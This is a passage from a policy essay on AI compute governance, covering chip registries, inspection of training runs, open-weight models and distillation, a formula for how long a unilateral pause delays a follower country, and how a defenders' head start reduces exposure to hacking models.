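Verification would also require a record of where the chips are. Chipmakers could register new ones as they leave the factory, which is feasible because few companies produce them. Tracing the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents already in use would be harder, though most belong to a few large companies.

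Inspectors would then need to know what each large cluster was doing. The same chips can train a model or run it for customers, and reinforcement learning alternates between updating the model and running it to generate many answers. A developer could log its training and save copies of the weights along the way. Inspectors could pick a short stretch at random, repeat the calculations on trusted machines, and check that they led from one saved copy to the next. This would confirm the training the developer had declared. To detect undeclared training, inspectors would also have to compare the declared work with the cluster's electricity use and network traffic, and look for runs split between several sites.

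Open weights also complicate a limit on training compute, because a developer can start from Kimi K3 and skip pre-training. If the limit counted only new calculations, several developers could train the same model in turn, each staying under the limit. Inspectors would also have to count the calculations used to train the starting model, and distillation would require a similar rule for the teacher model.

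### One country that refuses

People often object that a single uncooperative country defeats every measure, and for bans on publication this is nearly right. An article in Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng as saying that weights spread worldwide within minutes and that an American ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers". The article compares his point to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. But a smuggler has to bring in each gun separately, while one published copy of a model can supply the whole world.

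The objection that a target country won't cooperate doesn't undermine chip controls, which already assume it won't. Chip controls still need the consent of the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment. Defenses against distillation and rules for government purchases don't depend on foreign consent.

For limits on training, the result depends on how fast the uncooperative country can advance alone. Suppose it is *L* months behind the leader and progresses at a fraction *s* of the leader's old speed once the leader stops. An ability that the leader would have reached in *m* months then arrives late by

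delay = (*L* + *m*) ÷ *s* − *m*.

Suppose the leader pauses with the follower six months behind. An ability the leader would have reached in six months then arrives six months late if the follower progresses at the leader's full speed, and 18 months late at half speed. Nobody has measured this relative speed, *s*, but a shortage of chips and the loss of stronger models to copy would both lower it. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, who put China about seven months behind in his April 2026 testimony, attributed the gap to its weakness in capital, talent and semiconductors. A unilateral pause eventually lets the follower take the lead, which many governments would consider unacceptable even in exchange for an 18-month delay.

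China may not refuse, though. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July for openness in AI and, in the same speech, for "security and controllability". Webster thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance the two. Another Lawfare article rejects the assumption that the United States can't regulate AI because China won't. Both governments have reasons to fear models that help criminals attack banks, whatever they think of each other. A separate bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would add some pressure by denying advanced chips to countries without laws against AI's dangers.

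### What a delay can buy

Most of these measures delay an ability rather than prevent it, and they do so in two ways. Better defenses against distillation, or a decision to hold back weights, lengthen the lag *L*, during which defenders with access to the closed model can use it while most attackers can't. A limit on training postpones *t*, the date when anyone first has the ability. This also delays defenders' access to the new tool, but it gives governments more time to write rules and companies more time to repair what they can with existing models.

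Suppose defenders with early access to a hacking model need a month to find the important flaws in a product, and the product's developer needs two more months to fix them. Each month after that, half of the users who still lack the fixes install them.

| Head start | Users still exposed when attackers get the model |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 100% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 12.5% |

In this example, extending the delay from four months to six cut exposure to a quarter, while the first three months alone protected nobody. In practice, a browser can update within days, but a hospital may keep old equipment running for years. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 could therefore have helped some browser users but almost no hospitals.

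A head start is worth less if the people who need it can't use the model. The June order ended such work at Anthropic's customers, though Mayer Brown reports that the government later authorized release to selected trusted partners. In biology, useful preparations such as vaccines, better outbreak detection and checks on synthetic DNA orders may take years. A delay of a few months would then help only if governments had already begun.
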